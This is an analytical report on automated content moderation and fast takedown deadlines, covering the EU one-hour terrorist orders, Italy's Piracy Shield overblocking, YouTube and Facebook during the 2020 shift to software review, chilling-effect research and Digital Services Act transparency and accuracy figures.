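Several interviewees thought the regulation's emphasis on speed had encouraged automation. Experts with moderation experience recalled that major platforms stepped up their efforts when the Commission proposed the law, apparently hoping to make it unnecessary. This suggests that proposed regulation can change a company's systems before any deadline exists. It is weaker evidence about the one-hour limit, because the companies had other reasons to act, including the volume of uploads and the 2019 Christchurch attack, which the gunman streamed live. FRA had no before-and-after figures that could separate these causes.

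Large platforms find most terrorist content with their own tools, long before an authority flags it. Interviewees said that software usually deletes matches with known material, while people usually review what a classifier flags. But the reviewers are often contractors with 10 to 20 seconds for each item and a limit on how many doubtful cases they can pass to specialists. According to one outside expert, a reviewer who has reached that limit will click "Remove" because it is safer. That would be over-removal by a person rushed by the company's quotas rather than by the law. Posts that authorities flag go straight to specialist staff.

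FRA concludes that Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal by both authorities and platforms. Arabic words can change meaning between dialects and contexts, and officials said translation tools were of limited use. Authorities and platforms also rely heavily on official lists of terrorist organisations, most of which are jihadist. A refugee writing about daily life under the Taliban may therefore attract attention that someone writing about an unlisted far-right group would not. Interviewees said orders increased after the 7 October 2023 attacks and mostly targeted pro-Palestinian content.

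About 84% of the orders sent through the European system by March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and about 13% concerned right-wing extremism. These figures alone do not show discrimination. Jihadists carried out 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, including the deadliest, and more than half of the officials interviewed said that other material is harder to classify. Right-wing extremists, for example, often use jokes and memes that are close to the limit of what is legal. A higher share of mistaken orders against one group would be evidence of discrimination, but nobody has published that comparison. FRA's conclusion is based on plausible mechanisms and consistent testimony, which other studies of error rates in moderation can partly test.

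The regulation requires the Commission to carry out its own evaluation, scheduled for 2026, which must cover effects on freedom of expression. FRA recommends evaluating the law again once people have used its remedies.

### Thirty minutes to block a football stream

Italy set an even shorter limit for pirated broadcasts. A law that its parliament passed unanimously in July 2023 gives internet providers 30 minutes to block the source of an illegal stream. A 24-hour limit would be useless for a football match, because a pirated broadcast is worth most while the match is being played. Providers receive the blocking requests through Piracy Shield, a system run by the communications regulator, AGCOM.

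A copyright holder enters the addresses to be blocked and uploads evidence of piracy. The system stores the evidence, but neither AGCOM nor the internet providers check it before the block takes effect. To address the risk of mistakes, the law makes the copyright holder responsible for the accuracy of the request. Piracy Shield therefore works more like a private notice that nobody may refuse than an order from an authority that has examined the content.

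Internet providers can block their customers' access to a stream on someone else's server, but they cannot delete it. They block either a domain name or an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the network. Blocking a domain name usually affects one site or service, but blocking an IP address can cut off thousands of unrelated websites that share it.

In February 2024, within the system's first month, a block on one address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. On the evening of 19 October 2024, a copyright holder asked for a block on drive.usercontent.google.com, a domain name that Google Drive and YouTube need to work. Italians lost access to both services for several hours, and some effects lasted into the next day.

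### Counting the wrongly blocked sites

AGCOM does not publish the list of blocked addresses, and it has reportedly rejected several freedom-of-information requests for it. For *90th Minute*, a 2025 study led from the University of Twente, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues started from a list leaked online. The leaker described the data as random, so the researchers compared it with two public websites for checking whether an address is blocked, one run by AGCOM and one by an Italian internet provider. They confirmed 10,918 IP addresses and 42,654 domain names that Piracy Shield had blocked between February 2024 and June 2025. Most of the IP addresses but fewer than half of the domain names were still blocked.

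The researchers then checked whether other websites depended on the blocked addresses. They used records for about 262 million domain names and scanned another 1.8 billion web names from public security-certificate logs. Excluding names that Piracy Shield had itself targeted, they found 7,114 that the blocks wholly or partly affected in June 2025. Of these, 1,931 responded when visited. Based on the landing pages, the researchers classified 510 as unrelated to streaming and 617 as related, and could not classify the other 804.

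The 510 sites included those of a car mechanic, an accountant, a nunnery and several shops. Nineteen Albanian websites were unreachable because they shared a single blocked IP address. The researchers found that earlier blocks had affected another 665 unrelated sites. A Portuguese hosting company noticed that its email no longer reached Italian customers and asked for a new IP address, without knowing that Piracy Shield had blocked the old one.

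These are probably minimum figures, since the researchers could not see every site and left out those they could not classify. But a few sites with harmless landing pages may have carried illegal streams on other pages. The counts do not measure how many people the blocks affected. Only nine of the 510 sites were Italian, and some of the others may have had hardly any visitors in Italy.

Blocks on just 131 IP addresses caused 508 of the 510 cases. Those addresses are about 1.2% of the IP addresses still blocked, so for most blocks the researchers could not confirm any collateral damage. But because so many sites can share an address, even a low rate of bad requests can cut off many lawful sites. The usual measures of precision don't count this harm, because a copyright holder can be right that an address carries an illegal stream even when most of the sites blocked with it are lawful.

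### How much of the damage comes from the deadline?

Half an hour is too short for a court hearing. Copyright holders submitted 3,782 requests in 16 months, each listing about 14 addresses or names. Requests cluster around matches, with 38% submitted on Sundays, or about 20 on an average Sunday, so a reviewer could not have investigated every one thoroughly. A small team could probably have caught the most obvious mistakes within 30 minutes, such as a request that names Google, but Italy's law does not require anyone to check for them.

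Much of the remaining damage came from blocks that lasted too long. Affected sites stayed blocked for about 320 days on average, although the match that prompted a block would have ended within hours. Pirates often rent IP addresses and then abandon them, and the next customer inherits the block. Sommese and colleagues found 451 still-blocked addresses that had been leased out only after Piracy Shield blocked them. The 30-minute limit applied only to starting a block, so Italy could have kept it and let each block expire after the match.

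In France, by comparison, a regulator has verified copyright holders' reports since 2022 before internet providers block a sports stream, and each block lasts for a set period. Sommese and colleagues report few complaints about collateral damage there and think the time limit on blocks is probably the reason. The evidence is suggestive, but nobody has searched for wrongly blocked sites in France as thoroughly as Sommese and colleagues did in Italy. France has since passed a bill to allow immediate blocking, which could better show what verification contributes.

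Italy has made some corrections. Since October 2024, owners of blocked addresses have been able to ask AGCOM to lift a block, which can take up to five days, and anyone can check on a public website whether an address is blocked. But the same 2024 reform allowed blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the term, so Italy accepted in advance some harm to lawful sites. Elisa Giomi, an AGCOM commissioner, called for the system to be suspended after the major incidents.

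Sommese and colleagues want Italy to stop blocking IP addresses and to block domain names only as a last resort and only during the event. They also doubt that the current system works well. Of the 6,630 blocked domain names they could track over time, 4,039 later pointed to at least one new address that was not on the blocklist. Viewers whose internet settings bypassed the domain-name block could still have reached those streams.

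The Italian system is highly automated, but it contains no classifier. Software passes a person's request to the internet providers, and the mistakes come from the request, the choice of an IP address as the target or the failure to lift the block later. Platforms need even less software to comply with the EU's one-hour orders. If the authority that issued an order is wrong, a more accurate moderation tool won't help, because the platform has to remove the post anyway. The same applies to the official orders that platforms in India must obey within three hours. A longer deadline for such orders would protect lawful speech only if somebody had the time and the power to reject them.

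## From 2020: accuracy and speech when machines replace reviewers

The spring of 2020 offers a better test of moderation software than Piracy Shield or the EU's one-hour orders, because under both of those systems a person has already chosen the target. That spring, the covid-19 pandemic led large platforms to send reviewers home and leave more decisions to software, though no takedown deadline prompted the change. The companies expected mistakes. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told reporters that automated review might make the company "a little less effective in the near term", as LAist reported, and Twitter and YouTube gave similar warnings.

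### YouTube casts a wider net

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules and people to check them. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When most of that checking became impossible, the company considered two options. It could scale back the software and remove only what the remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos online. Or it could let the software remove many videos that no person had seen, knowing that some broke no rule.

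YouTube chose the second option and openly accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety. Its removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 in the first quarter of 2020 to 921,000 in the second, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

The table compares that second quarter with earlier and later ones. The 2019 figures come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* and the 2020 figures from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020). YouTube published the 2022 figures in a blog post, and the last row comes from Google's *Transparency Report*.

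| Quarter | Videos removed | Removals appealed | Videos reinstated | Reinstated, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5,887,021 | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 166,000 | 41,000 | 25% |
| April–June 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| July–September 2022 | 5.6 million | 271,000 | 29,000 | 11% |
| A later quarter, published by March 2025 | 9,456,987 | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% |

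Users appealed 2.7% of removals in the first quarter of 2020 and 2.9% in the second, but their appeals were twice as likely to succeed in the second quarter. This is good evidence that removals had become less accurate.

The figures are not perfectly comparable. TheWrap gives 5.6 million removals for early 2020, not 6.1 million, and the lower figure better fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. Some appeals fall in a later quarter than the removals they challenge. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against actions other than removal, such as age restrictions, and corrected its 2019 reinstatement figures. None of this seems enough to explain a fourfold rise in reinstatements.

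The number of wrongful removals is much harder to estimate. If YouTube decided the appeals correctly, at least the 161,000 videos it reinstated were wrongly removed, or 1.4% of the quarter's removals. Half of the appealed removals were reversed, and applying that rate to all removals would give 5.7 million mistakes, which is probably far too high because spammers have less reason to appeal than people who did nothing wrong.

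But some people with a good case never appeal. In June 2020 YouTube admitted that it had wrongly deleted videos by a Syrian student journalist named Razzouk, and it restored 17 of them. Nobody had appealed, and YouTube looked again only because the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about the account, according to the Taipei Times (2020).

### Finding a video is not the same as deciding to remove it

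YouTube's software was the first to detect 95% of the videos removed in the second quarter of 2020, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). The share was already about 90% at the end of 2019, when reviewers were still working in the office, so it doesn't measure how far machines had replaced people. Android Central misread the earlier figure when it wrote that YouTube had removed nearly 5.3 million videos "without any human involvement". The figure counts videos that software found first, many of which a reviewer then checked.

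The pandemic barely changed how YouTube found videos, but it changed what happened after they were flagged. If reviewers normally cleared at least two million flagged videos a quarter, then in a quarter like the last one of 2019 they would have spared more than 25% of the videos the software flagged. Not all of those videos would have come down without review, because the company could still have ignored the weaker flags. But the estimate gives an idea of how much accuracy depended on human review.

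YouTube began bringing reviewers back within months. In September 2020 its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the *Financial Times* that machines could not be as precise as people, and that people were especially useful for reviewing hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. Tubefilter's *YouTube Bringing More Human Mods Back To Work After Coronavirus-Related Pause* (2020) quotes Mohan as saying that the spring policy might have led to a "slightly higher number of videos" coming down, although the number had almost doubled.

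The return to human review seems to have lasted. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*, in the version online in April 2026, describe software removing spam and new copies of videos that the company has already judged. Human reviewers assess the other videos that software flags.

Appeals have also succeeded less often since 2020, even compared with the months before the pandemic. Better software, the return of reviewers and a change in who appeals could all have contributed. Users contested about 5% of removals in the two later quarters, compared with less than 2% in late 2019, and the additional appeals may have been weaker.

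### Facebook removes less of some things and more of others

Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020 too, but its removals did not all move in the same direction. The figures below come from the company's report for the second quarter and from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020). They count every item the company acted on, usually by removing it but sometimes by adding a warning label.

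| Category | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 911,000 |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 479,000 |

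In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), Facebook's vice president for integrity, explains that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation, and that their decisions also helped its software find copies. With fewer reviewers, it acted on fewer of these posts. For hate speech it had better software, which it had recently extended in several languages. This explanation is more convincing than Tubefilter's inference, drawn from a report in Protocol, that Facebook had chosen to err on the side of removing less, because hate speech removals rose.

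Even this explanation is incomplete. Facebook had acted on 5 million posts about suicide and self-injury in the last quarter of 2019, so most of the decline came before the second quarter of 2020, and reviewers had left only in March. Facebook was also improving its hate speech tools, so some of the increase in action on hate speech would probably have happened without the pandemic.

As some reviewers returned, the number of violent and graphic posts that Facebook acted on rose again, to 19.2 million in the third quarter, according to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020). The number of hate speech posts it acted on stayed at 22.1 million.

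Facebook's figures are much less useful than YouTube's for counting mistakes, because the company largely stopped hearing appeals. Users could say they disagreed, but the company warned them that it probably would not look at the post again. In the first quarter, Instagram restored 16,200 images on appeal after removing them as child nudity or exploitation. In the second quarter it restored ten, according to the digital rights group EFF. The lack of appeals, rather than better accuracy, explains most of that drop.

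In the terrorism category, Facebook restored 199,200 posts in the first quarter, about 3% of those it had acted on, and 533,000 in the second, about 6%. Instagram restored only 70 such posts. Facebook restored all 533,000 without an appeal, so its users' access to appeals, which is EFF's explanation, cannot account for the difference. Facebook may have corrected a few faulty entries in a database of known material, each of which had caused thousands of copies to be removed. In that case, the number of posts restored would be far higher than the number of separate misjudgements.

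### Two changes at once

The YouTube episode is stronger evidence than a collection of absurd deletions because the change was sudden and unrelated to speech law, and because YouTube predicted the mistakes and then published figures consistent with that prediction. But YouTube replaced people with software and became more willing to remove doubtful videos at the same time. The second change would have increased wrongful removals even if YouTube had kept every reviewer.

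A platform that loses its reviewers can either leave more harmful content up or remove more innocent content. YouTube chose the latter. Fines for leaving unlawful content up would give a platform short of reviewers more reason to make the same choice.

People stuck at home may also have uploaded different videos. YouTube mostly stopped issuing strikes, which can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos removed without human review. The owners of those videos had less reason to appeal, so the count of reinstatements may have missed more mistakes than usual. YouTube was also applying its own rules, so a removal could be correct under them even if the video was lawful.

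### Reviewers make mistakes too

Before the pandemic, more than a fifth of appeals against YouTube removals succeeded. Tubefilter (2020) reports that Matt Koval, who represented YouTube to video makers, considered this normal and cited similar rates at Reddit (19.2%) and Facebook (24.2%). Koval argued that a very high rate would suggest many errors, while a very low one would suggest that the company never corrected them. His argument is a fair reason for caution in interpreting any single rate, including the 50% of spring 2020.

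Human moderators made some of the documented errors. In one case, Facebook took down a page and restored it about 12 weeks later, after TIME magazine asked about it. The company said a moderator had wrongly flagged several videos but declined to say which.

Human reviewers also miss posts that break the rules. According to Gizmodo, Caitlin Carlson of Seattle University and a colleague reported 300 posts that they believed broke Facebook's rules, and moderators removed only about half. Carlson and Facebook may have understood the rules differently, but reviewers who applied them as the public reads them would have removed more.

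Haste probably makes this worse. FRA's interviewees said contractors had only seconds to review each item, and Fiala and Husovec's students made many mistakes under a similar time limit. But neither source compares hurried people with software on the same posts.

### Why the same mistakes keep coming back

In an example from YouTube, a Hitler speech at a Nuremberg rally may break its hate speech rule if posted with no context, but would probably be allowed inside a documentary that condemns the Nazis. YouTube wrote in 2022 that a model may have more trouble with this distinction than a person.

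News reporting causes the same difficulty, because footage of an atrocity can look identical whether the person posting it wants to celebrate the killing or document it. Human Rights Watch says such footage has helped document chemical attacks in Syria and a crackdown in Sudan, and that platforms' algorithms now remove some posts before any user sees them. A journalist may then have no public copy to point to when asking for help.

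Jokes and exaggeration are difficult for a related reason. Facebook acknowledges in its policy on violence that people commonly make threats they do not mean. "I'll kill my brother if he tells me how it ends" contains a threat, a target and a condition. Recognizing it as harmless requires general knowledge of how people talk about films. Satire is even harder, because a good parody of a bigot may use the bigot's exact words.

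Suppose that 100 comments consist only of the same slur. In 70 of them, the writer is abusing someone. In the other 30, members of the targeted group are using the word among themselves, as people often do with slurs they have reclaimed. A model given only the text has to treat all 100 alike, so its precision is 70% if it removes them and its recall is zero if it keeps them. More training cannot improve on this, because the text does not contain the information that separates the two uses. A human reviewer given only the text faces the same limit. The software would need the rest of the conversation, or some information about who is speaking to whom.

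All 30 wrongful removals in this example affect the group the rule is supposed to protect. Dialect can produce a similar result for a different reason. A classifier learns from posts that people have labelled, and labellers who do not speak a dialect may mark a friendly insult as abuse. The classifier then repeats their mistake on a much larger scale. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) cites earlier research that found automated systems may struggle with context and dialect.

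A classifier trained on few labelled posts in a language may remove too much or too little. Coverage was uneven in 2020. Rosen attributes part of the jump in hate speech removals to new or better tools in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese, which suggests that software had previously missed a good deal in those languages. When removals rise after such an expansion, speakers of the language may be gaining protection they lacked, losing more lawful posts, or both.

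A single accuracy figure can hide these differences. Suppose two groups each write 10,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules. A classifier catches 90 of the violating posts in each group, but wrongly flags 1% of the first group's lawful posts and 2% of the second's. It classifies about 98.4% of all 20,000 posts correctly, yet flags 99 lawful posts from the first group and 198 from the second. Platforms' overall reinstatement rates also hide this difference, even more so if one group is less willing to appeal.

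EFF says that automated removal of violent and extremist content disproportionately harms Muslim and Arab communities. FRA reached a similar conclusion about the risk in Europe. But the transparency reports of 2020 don't break down error rates by language or community, so they can't show how large the gap is.

### What newer models change

The classifiers that replaced reviewers in 2020 are outdated, and their error rates are a poor guide to current software. Many gave each post a single score. A modern language model can read a written rule together with a video's full transcript, so it has a much better chance of detecting that a documentary condemns the speech it quotes. It may also recognize a joke that a system trained to spot threatening words would miss.

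A person needs more time to read more context, while a model can read a long conversation in seconds. If a model given that context makes fewer mistakes than a hurried reviewer, a deadline that pushes work onto software could reduce over-removal. But if the platform sends the model only the reported comment, to save money or because nobody built a way to supply the rest of the conversation, the 70% limit in the example above applies to even the newest model.

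A model would need more than a good average score to justify replacing reviewers. The test would have to cover each language separately and check whether the model gives the same answer when a post is reworded without changing its meaning. It would also have to include cases that reviewers find hard, because almost any model would score well on a queue of obvious spam.

### How people react to a removal

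A wrongful removal may also affect what people post afterwards. Researchers use the term "chilling effect" when people hold back lawful speech for fear of the consequences. The results of studies that measured behaviour look very different from those of studies that asked people what they would do.

Matias, Mou and colleagues (2023), in *Do Automated Legal Threats Reduce Freedom of Expression Online?*, examined 5,171,111 tweets from 9,818 Twitter accounts that had received copyright takedown notices. They compared each account's tweeting trend before and after the notice. On average, people posted 3.2% fewer tweets afterwards, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, and their daily tweeting went from increasing to declining.

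The effect is statistically clear, but its cause is less clear. According to Osgoode Hall Law School's *Lumen Researcher Interview Series*, the accounts received their notices in January and February 2020, just before the pandemic disrupted people's habits. People may also be more likely to receive a notice when they are posting unusually often, and would then have slowed down anyway. Comparing these accounts with similar ones that received no notice would help rule out both explanations. Matias and colleagues planned such a comparison when they published their preliminary results in 2020.

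The researchers also did not examine which tweets people stopped writing, so we can't tell whether the legal threat chilled lawful speech, such as film reviews, or only stopped infringement, such as posting pirated football clips. The complainants were the ones using automation, so the result concerns how people react to a legal threat, not how accurate Twitter's software is.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, came closer to isolating the effect of automated moderation. They studied 412 million public Facebook comments that adults in the United States wrote in English in the summer of 2022. A classifier gave each comment a score for violence and incitement. Facebook usually hid comments that scored above one threshold, and usually deleted those above a higher one and warned the people who wrote them. A comment just below a threshold is much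 like one just above it, so any difference in what happened next was probably due to the intervention.

After Facebook deleted their comments, people posted less at first. Their posting gradually recovered, but they continued to write fewer comments that Facebook later hid or deleted. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other participants. Hiding comments had only small effects, none statistically significant.

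This is the best evidence here that automated deletion can improve behaviour without driving people away. But Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured rule-breaking by how often Facebook intervened, and much of that intervention was automated. If the classifier regularly mistook a certain kind of joke for a threat, people who learned to stop making such jokes would count as better behaved. The comparison also covers only comments near the thresholds and does not measure how many deletions were correct.

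The French culture ministry's survey asked people about their own past experience, which is weaker evidence than observed behaviour but stronger than a guess about the future. Communia's summary of the results implies that more than 700,000 people, or 1.4% of French internet users, had successfully challenged a block. The total excludes everyone who was wrongly blocked and did nothing. It also relies on people remembering accurately, and it does not show whether they posted less afterwards.

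Jon Penney's survey, published in *Privacy and Legal Automation* (2019), asked 1,296 people to imagine that they or a friend had received a takedown notice. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reports that 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics, and 72% said they would be less likely to share material they had made. Women were less willing than men to challenge a mistaken takedown. Clear legal information seemed to reduce the chilling effect.

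The 75% and the 3.2% can both be right, because the first is a share of people and the second is an average change in the number of tweets. If three-quarters of users each dropped one sensitive subject and tweeted about something else, the total might hardly change. But it is easy to tell a survey that you would be more careful, and people who return to a platform the next day may forget their resolution. The survey is better evidence that takedowns worry people than of how much speech takedowns prevent.

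People can also post less even when nothing is removed. In *Legal Threats and Online Dissent*, Magesan, Morales and Muço (2026) studied a 2020 Turkish law that required social media companies to open local offices and give the government user data on request. They used 7 million posts from more than 700 Twitter users to compare critics of the law with groups it was unlikely to affect, such as celebrities. Critics and political exiles posted 15 to 20% less once the law took effect, even though the platforms had done little to comply with it. Fear of being identified may explain this better than fear of having posts deleted. The effect faded in the long run without visible enforcement.

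## From 2022: the EU Digital Services Act and automation without a fixed deadline

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is a useful comparison because it covers the same large platforms as Germany's 24-hour rule but sets no fixed deadline. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024. If platforms answer notices quickly and leave most decisions to software under the DSA too, a statutory deadline cannot be the only reason they do so.

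The DSA's public database cannot show whether automation fell once the German rule ended. It opened in September 2023, a month after Google stopped applying the German Act to YouTube, so it has no data on automation under the old time limit.

### Duties without a fixed number of hours

Suppose a user in Lyon reports a post as an illegal threat. The platform must confirm receipt, handle the notice in a timely and non-arbitrary way, and tell the user its decision without undue delay. It must also explain how to challenge the decision and disclose any use of software in making it. If the notice makes the platform aware that the post is illegal, the platform keeps its safe harbour only if it acts expeditiously.

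If the platform removes the post, it must send the author a statement of reasons and file a copy in the public database. The author can object through the platform's internal complaint system, and so can the user in Lyon if the post stays up. The platform may not use software alone to decide these complaints. Whoever loses can take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, usually at no charge. The platform pays for the procedure and must take part in good faith, but the decision is not binding.

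Platforms have struggled with the duty to inform people promptly. According to the accounting firm KPMG, 43% of the independent audit reports for 2024/2025 gave a negative opinion on this duty, more than for any other provision.

Platforms must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that a national regulator has certified as expert in illegal content. HateAid became one in June 2025, after a process that took more than eight months. The German regulator required it to have every report made or approved by someone who had passed at least the first state law examination. Such vetting should make trusted flaggers' notices more reliable than the average complaint, but they lead to few removals. The figures collected from eight large platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) add up to fewer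 than 3,500 actions on these notices in the second half of 2025.

### A voluntary 24-hour target

A softer time limit for hate speech exists alongside the DSA. In 2016 Facebook, Twitter, Microsoft and YouTube signed a code of conduct promising to review most reported hate speech within 24 hours (*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, 2025). In January 2025 the European Commission endorsed a revised version as a code under the DSA. Its signatories agree to review at least half of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours.

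The code is voluntary, but independent auditors check every year whether the largest signatories follow it, and it helps determine whether they meet the DSA's duties on managing risk. HateAid also uses 24 hours as a benchmark for "without undue delay". Platforms therefore still face time pressure under the DSA, although one that takes 30 hours to decide on a difficult post does not break a fixed deadline.

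The first test of the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026), 41 organisations from 24 countries sent 3,356 notices. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours, which met the target, and removed 60.6% of the reported content.

These rates depend on which notices count. In the European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026), every platform that received notices except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, often because the organisation had used the wrong reporting channel. TikTok received 362 notices but treated only 241 as valid. It reviewed about nine in ten within 24 hours, both in ordinary channels and in those reserved for designated organisations. It removed 67.7% of the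 content reported through ordinary channels and 83.8% of the content reported through the reserved ones. Because review speeds were similar, something else explains the gap, perhaps the quality of the notices or TikTok's trust in their senders.

Under the old code, the share of notices reviewed within 24 hours fell from 90.4% in 2020 to 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022, according to EUbusiness' *Fight against online hate speech in Europe falters* (2022). The target did not change during this decline, so a promise to act within 24 hours did not by itself keep platforms fast. The Commission warns against comparing the 2025 result with these figures because the method has changed.

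### Quick answers to notices

Truong and colleagues found that most platforms reported median reaction times of under 24 hours in 2024. HateAid's tests gave broadly similar results. Between April 2024 and July 2025, it reported 301 items that its lawyers considered very likely to be illegal. Within a day, X answered 99% of HateAid's notices, Facebook 80% and Instagram 63%. TikTok answered about 87% within a day in 2024 and 64% in 2025.

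Such figures leave out notices that never get an answer. YouTube usually replied within a day when it replied, but HateAid received no decision on 48% of its YouTube notices in 2024 and 34% in 2025. Ordinary users can also fare much worse than such figures suggest. The Slovak group digiQ found a median of 41 days at Facebook for notices sent through the DSA's general channel, according to INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*. TikTok's median was half an hour, but nearly 80% of the reported content stayed up.

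In 2024, 62% of TikTok's answers to HateAid's notices and 76% of its answers to HateAid's complaints arrived after exactly 30 minutes. Many of the slower decisions also came at exact half-hour intervals. HateAid suspects undisclosed automation, which would be illegal for complaints if no person took part. TikTok says that software first checks a notice against the company's own rules, and that a person considers the law only if the software finds no violation. The timing alone doesn't prove that software made the decisions, because a system that sends out people's decisions in batches could produce the same intervals.

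X raises a similar suspicion. It answered 30% of HateAid's notices in under ten minutes while stating that people oversee every review.

TikTok could meet a deadline on notices without using software. It received 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, with a median time to action of about three hours, according to Social Media Today. That is roughly 307 a day. Ten reviewers working at the pace assumed earlier, 30 notices an hour each, would finish a day's reports in about an hour if the reports all arrived together, though the reviewers would need to read many languages. Automattic, which owns the much smaller platform Tumblr, reports that it has not used automated means for such notices.

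Platforms answered quickly, but after a first notice they removed 44% of the items HateAid reported in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The sample is small and HateAid does not present it as representative, but lawyers had selected these cases for their clarity.

Facebook's record suggests that a platform's own rules can matter more than the legal duty. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on some political and religious content. Facebook removed 65% of HateAid's items after a first notice in 2024, but only 41% in 2025. The law had not changed, and HateAid found that Facebook now left up insults comparable to those it had removed in 2024. Different posts in the two years may explain part of the fall, but it is consistent with the German evidence that platforms check their own rules first.

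The reporting forms also steer users toward complaints under company rules rather than the law. HateAid counted five clicks to report a threat on Facebook as a breach of the company's rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. Users who take the shorter route give up the right under the DSA to a prompt, reasoned answer, usually without knowing it.

### Most removals start without a legal notice

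Since July 2025, platforms have had to prepare their transparency reports on a common template. The first of these reports cover the second half of 2025. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), their categories now match those of the public database. Anyone can therefore compare the reports with the database.

Trujillo and colleagues did so for Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. In their own reports, these platforms counted almost 794 million actions taken on their own initiative under their terms of service, including YouTube's actions on advertisements, and about 1.15 million actions taken after legal notices from people other than trusted flaggers. That is nearly 700 own-initiative actions for each action that followed such a notice.

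Kieran Maynard, who compiles the reports, points out that "own initiative" covers all of a platform's enforcement of its own terms, whether or not software detected the content. TikTok, though, said it took down 96.3% of the content it removed for breaking its rules before any user had reported it.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced platforms' own terms. Some of the content removed under those terms may also have been illegal, because the figure reflects only the ground each platform chose. LinkedIn and Pinterest told the Commission that when content breaks both the law and their rules, they record only the rule violation. Snapchat used a database field to mark such overlaps, and ticked it for 28.9% of its actions under its terms.

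AlgoSoc's *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) summarizes research by Charis Papaevangelou and Fabio Votta on more than 400 million statements of reasons. The research found that platforms applied over 99% of moderation decisions uniformly across the EU and its close partners in the European Economic Area. If a platform stretched its house rules to fit one country's law, as Heldt feared, users in all these countries would usually be affected.

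TikTok filed 169 million statements for the second half of 2025, or some 920,000 a day, and marked about 91% of them as fully automated. Reading them all would take more than 3,800 people working eight hours every day, if each person read 30 an hour. The volume alone explains the automation, as it does with Google's copyright requests.

A deadline for notices has a limited direct effect because it governs a very small share of removals. It could still matter a great deal to someone whose lawful post attracts a false complaint. The DSA figures can't show how much of their scanning platforms do to prevent complaints.

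### How accurate the platforms consider their software

The DSA requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is. Trujillo and colleagues collected the overall accuracy figures from the first harmonised reports.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
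| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.8% | 98.65% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.27% | 99.96% |

Accuracy normally means the share of all items that the software classifies correctly, including harmless ones it leaves alone. A high score is therefore easy to reach when violations are rare. Facebook reports 100% accuracy, presumably after rounding, although its recall implies that the software misses 48% of violating items.

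YouTube's figures are stranger, because taken at face value they mean its software catches only 15 of every 10,000 violating items. If all three figures describe the same items, about 1.1% of those items broke the rules. In a million items, the software would then flag about 19, 16 of them correctly, and miss nearly 10,800 violations. Its accuracy would still be 98.92%, the same as that of a tool that never flagged anything.

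Such poor recall is hard to reconcile with YouTube's earlier reports, in which software first detected more than nine in ten of the videos YouTube removed. The company may have counted only violations that software removed without human involvement, or made an error in the report. Trujillo and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct, so 0.15% is not a reliable measure of the share of harmful videos that YouTube finds.

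The same calculation works for the other platforms. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share of tested items that broke the rules is

v = (1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R).

This calculation puts the share of rule-breaking items at about 75% for X and, if TikTok's figures all describe the same set of items, about 96% for TikTok. Out of 1,000 such TikTok items, 36 would be acceptable, and the software would wrongly flag 22 of those. The platform would be unusable if the software flagged ordinary posts at that rate, so the test set probably consisted mostly of items the software had already singled out. In that case, we can learn little from TikTok's 97.6% precision about how often the platform removes lawful posts.

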